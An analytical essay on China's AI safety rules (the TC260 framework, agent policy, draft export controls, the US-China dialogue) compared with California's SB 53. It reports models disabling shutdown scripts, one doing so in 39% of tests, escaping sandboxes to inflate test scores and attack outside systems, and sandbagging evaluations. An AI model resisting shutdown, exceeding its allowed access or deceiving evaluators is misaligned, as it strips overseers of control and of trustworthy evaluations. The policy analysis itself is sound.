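The AI Safety Governance Framework covers many more dangers from frontier AI than the binding rules do. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has published a version each September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that version 2.0 was not binding but could preview future standards. China's foreign ministry likewise said version 3.0 sets out recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

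Over the three versions, the framing of loss of control has changed from a distant possibility to a current problem. Version 1.0 said only that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. Version 2.0 added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles (The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*). An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival.

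TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports, without naming companies, of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working. It also describes models that broke out of isolated environments to improve their test scores and intruded into real outside systems. The second behavior closely matches the July attack on Hugging Face, and the framework came out less than two months after OpenAI acknowledged its part in that attack. The preface also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that people should watch whether its pace and direction go beyond what humans can foresee and control.

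Version 3.0 also lists the deception of evaluators as a risk. A model may hide its real abilities, or detect that it is being tested and deliberately do worse, and the framework states that this undermines safety evaluations. This is important because China relies heavily on tests before launch.

Chinese officials have remained interested in the risk of biological weapons since version 2.0 of the framework advised developers to keep dangerous knowledge out of their training data. On 10 September 2026, four days before version 3.0 came out, AI Safety in China reported in the headline of a brief that China's AI regulator had flagged risks where AI meets biology. But every version of the framework is guidance, so none requires a company to find out whether its model could help someone make a pathogen.

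The treatment of open models is similar. The Carnegie Endowment found that version 2.0 recognised the misuse of open-source models but offered only a weak countermeasure. Version 3.0 states that people can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that nobody can repair every copy. The same passage criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit their safeguards. Version 3.0 also lists foreign export controls as an AI security risk, which shows how broad the term *anquan* can be.

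Version 3.0 comes close to a rule based on capability. It advises grading a system's risk by where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, and matching precautions to the grade. Version 2.0 introduced grading a year earlier, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. But The Indian Express reports that SemiAnalysis found no mandatory duties linked to a model's capability in version 3.0. A company that gave its own model the highest grade would have no additional legal duty under the framework.

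Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC has been in no hurry to issue new binding rules since its regulation of generative AI, and instead keeps its influence through TC260's annual updates. These updates can respond to events faster than a statute, which could hardly have taken account of July's incidents by September. But they don't do much good if companies are free to disregard them.

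### Rules for agents

The government has gone further in regulating agents than models in general. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. It requires developers to improve how they detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. Under the policy, users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and should keep the final say.

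These are sensible aims, but a duty to "improve" is hard to enforce. Fangcun AI found that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash disabled its shutdown software in 39% of tests. If DeepSeek reduced that to 30%, it would have improved, but the model would still often disable its shutdown software. A binding limit would need a defined test and a pass mark, as the content standard has.

A mandatory standard could supply both. China had begun drafting one for agent safety by September, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI said it would be the world's first. A TC260 report published in the spring laid some of the groundwork. It identified 11 threats and proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. The report concentrated on everyday problems such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools, but it also proposed limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

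The standard's scope will matter as much as its pass marks. Most of the incidents that Chinese developers have disclosed happened during training, so a standard that covers only finished products would miss them. Regulators seem aware of this kind of danger. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that get round sandboxes and attack real systems outside.

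Ding and Anderson report that in early November an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, said the country was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers and intended to build security into the development process. This makes it more likely that the agent standard will cover more than finished products. However, the official's statement of intent did not yet give developers any specific requirements to comply with.

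### The draft export controls

The commerce ministry's proposal of 16 October contains the closest thing to a Chinese rule based on capability. The ministry and the science ministry want to add 40 technologies to a catalogue of exports that China bans or restricts. Of the 23 that involve AI, the proposal would ban the export of six and require a licence to export the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026).

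One export ban covers AI that writes and adapts malicious code, evades detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Other bans cover models trained on the state's "core data" and AI agents for such sensitive systems (Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions*, 2026). A ministry spokesperson said the malicious-code AI could threaten "the shared security of humanity" if non-state groups obtained it (Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*).

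It isn't clear whether the ban would apply to a general-purpose model that is good at hacking. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think classification may depend partly on whether a system is designed specifically or mainly for a sensitive use. GLM-5.3, for example, is skilled at exploiting software flaws, but Z.ai sells it mostly as a programming model. Officials could read the ban broadly enough to include it, or could limit the ban to tools built for attacks.

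Exporters would need a licence to transfer the weights, source code, training methods and other core technology of the most capable models. A model would be covered if it passed any one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ computing operations in training, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on a recognised ranking.

According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the computing threshold by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. The reason is partly a shortage of chips and partly the way that Chinese laboratories build their models. Training compute is roughly

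operations = 6 × parameters active for each token × training tokens

A model can exceed the 2-trillion-parameter limit but stay far below the compute threshold, because many large models use only a small part of their network for each token. For example, training a model with 2.5 trillion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, with 50 billion parameters active at a time, would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, an eighth of the threshold. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models over the parameter limit, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. A developer could stay under the limit by building a slightly smaller model, but the top-ten test would be harder to avoid.

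The proposal is much weaker as a limit on open release. It does not cover technology that is already public, which in ChinaTalk's view gives companies a reason to release large models before the rules become final. The ministry has also promised automatic licences for open-source development, so those exports could go ahead once the company had registered.

This is odd if the purpose is to prevent misuse. A company might face a full review to license a powerful model's weights privately to one foreign customer, but might only need to register to release the same weights to everyone. The top-ten rule is also odd because it counts safety rankings, so a model could need a licence just for being unusually safe. Both rules make more sense as ways to protect valuable technology, which ChinaTalk identifies as the main purpose of the controls on frontier models. The bans on attack tools are more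 clearly connected to safety.

An export rule also governs who receives a technology and does not address how well its developer has tested it. Such a rule would not protect Chinese users from a faulty agent, nor would it have stopped the hacker in Zhuhai who used DeepSeek's online service against Chinese targets.

Since 16 October, exporters of technologies listed in the proposed catalogue have had to register before they sell them abroad, license them for use abroad or transfer them to a foreign owner, including in deals already under way. The catalogue was still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). The final version could easily be stricter or looser, since the ministry introduced registration partly to find out what companies export.

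### Xi's speech and the prospects for an AI law

Several specialists think political attention to AI safety rose sharply in July 2026. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that Xi's speech at the World AI Conference contained his first known reference to loss of control specifically in AI. He had raised the danger in January, but for future technologies in general. Xi also called for new laws, risk-monitoring systems, and emergency plans.

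Arcesati doubts the speech shows that Chinese leaders share foreign safety researchers' worry about models with the wrong goals. An essay published a day earlier in the Party's main theoretical journal used "human control" more broadly, to include preserving human judgement and power. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group links the change to Chinese models' growing capability. When they lagged far behind, Lu says, Beijing treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern and thought regulating applications was enough. Lu now sees a more proactive attitude but calls the requirements on those models "modest". Kendra Schaefer of Trivium expects more capability tests before release and stricter limits on what companies can release.

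A general AI law could make such tests compulsory. In August a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. Three groups of legal scholars have published drafts of a law, the latest from Nanjing University in April. But two articles in state media that month argued against a single law, one of them because conditions were "not ripe".

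The Nanjing draft also shows that a law might not close the gap. It treats some systems as high-risk because of their capabilities, but these include "large-scale dissemination" and "social mobilization". As in the content standard, the main concern is influence over the public. The draft covers the use of AI in critical infrastructure, which is a separate issue from whether a model could attack that infrastructure.

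### The dialogue with the United States

At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi also set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House named the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

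Trump immediately set limits, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His remark doesn't rule out warnings about an attack in progress, but it makes a detailed exchange about the abilities of US models unlikely.

In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the dialogue a more specific agenda, under which the two governments would warn each other about serious incidents and share best practices for testing advanced models, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports. This could be useful to China, whose own launch tests provide little information about dangerous capabilities. Sharing a method for measuring whether a model can help with a pathogen would reveal much less about how to build the model than sharing its weights or training data.

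Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the promise appeared in no written statement after the talks. It therefore rests on Bessent's account, and "involved" has no agreed definition.

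The talks produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Three days before the talks, Washington had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Bessent said in his speech that the two governments were still establishing the incident channel. If it works, it could shorten the time between discovering a danger and first warning about it. But a government can share only what it knows, and US officials, unlike Chinese officials, have no general guarantee of being told about serious incidents.

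### Comparing the rules in China and the United States

China regulates AI more than the United States does, at least at the national level. An American company can launch a chatbot without registering it with the federal government or submitting it to a content test. China also has national rules on labeling AI-generated content, AI companions and ethics reviews, and its regulators can delay a launch for months.

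Critics are right that these rules mostly miss frontier risk, regardless of how many are binding. SemiAnalysis found that they mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to assess or publish the risks that come with a model's capabilities.

The most relevant American rule is California's SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest of them must publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. California can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require a model to pass any test, and a company could comply with a fairly weak plan as long as it published and followed it.

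Neither China's published rules nor California's make a model's release depend on a test of dangerous capabilities. A model that refuses every forbidden question in China's content standard could pass the content test even if it can take over a company's network, and its developer would not have to measure that ability. In California, a large developer would have to disclose how it had assessed the danger, but could then release the model.

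Copying the California law would not close China's gap. By ChinaTalk's figures, no released Chinese model had reached the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations by late October, so the law would have applied to none of them. A Chinese version would need a different trigger, such as the parameter count in the export proposal. The results of a hacking test would be a better trigger and could also cover smaller models such as DeepSeek's Flash series.

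Both governments can also ask developers for things that no published rule requires. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that in June the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted the restrictions. Chinese officials have at least as much informal power, and the commerce ministry met leading developers before it published its proposal. Officials may have privately asked for tests that no rule mentions. If so, Chinese developers face stricter demands than those in the written rules, but a company that received no such request would still have no legal duty to run the tests.
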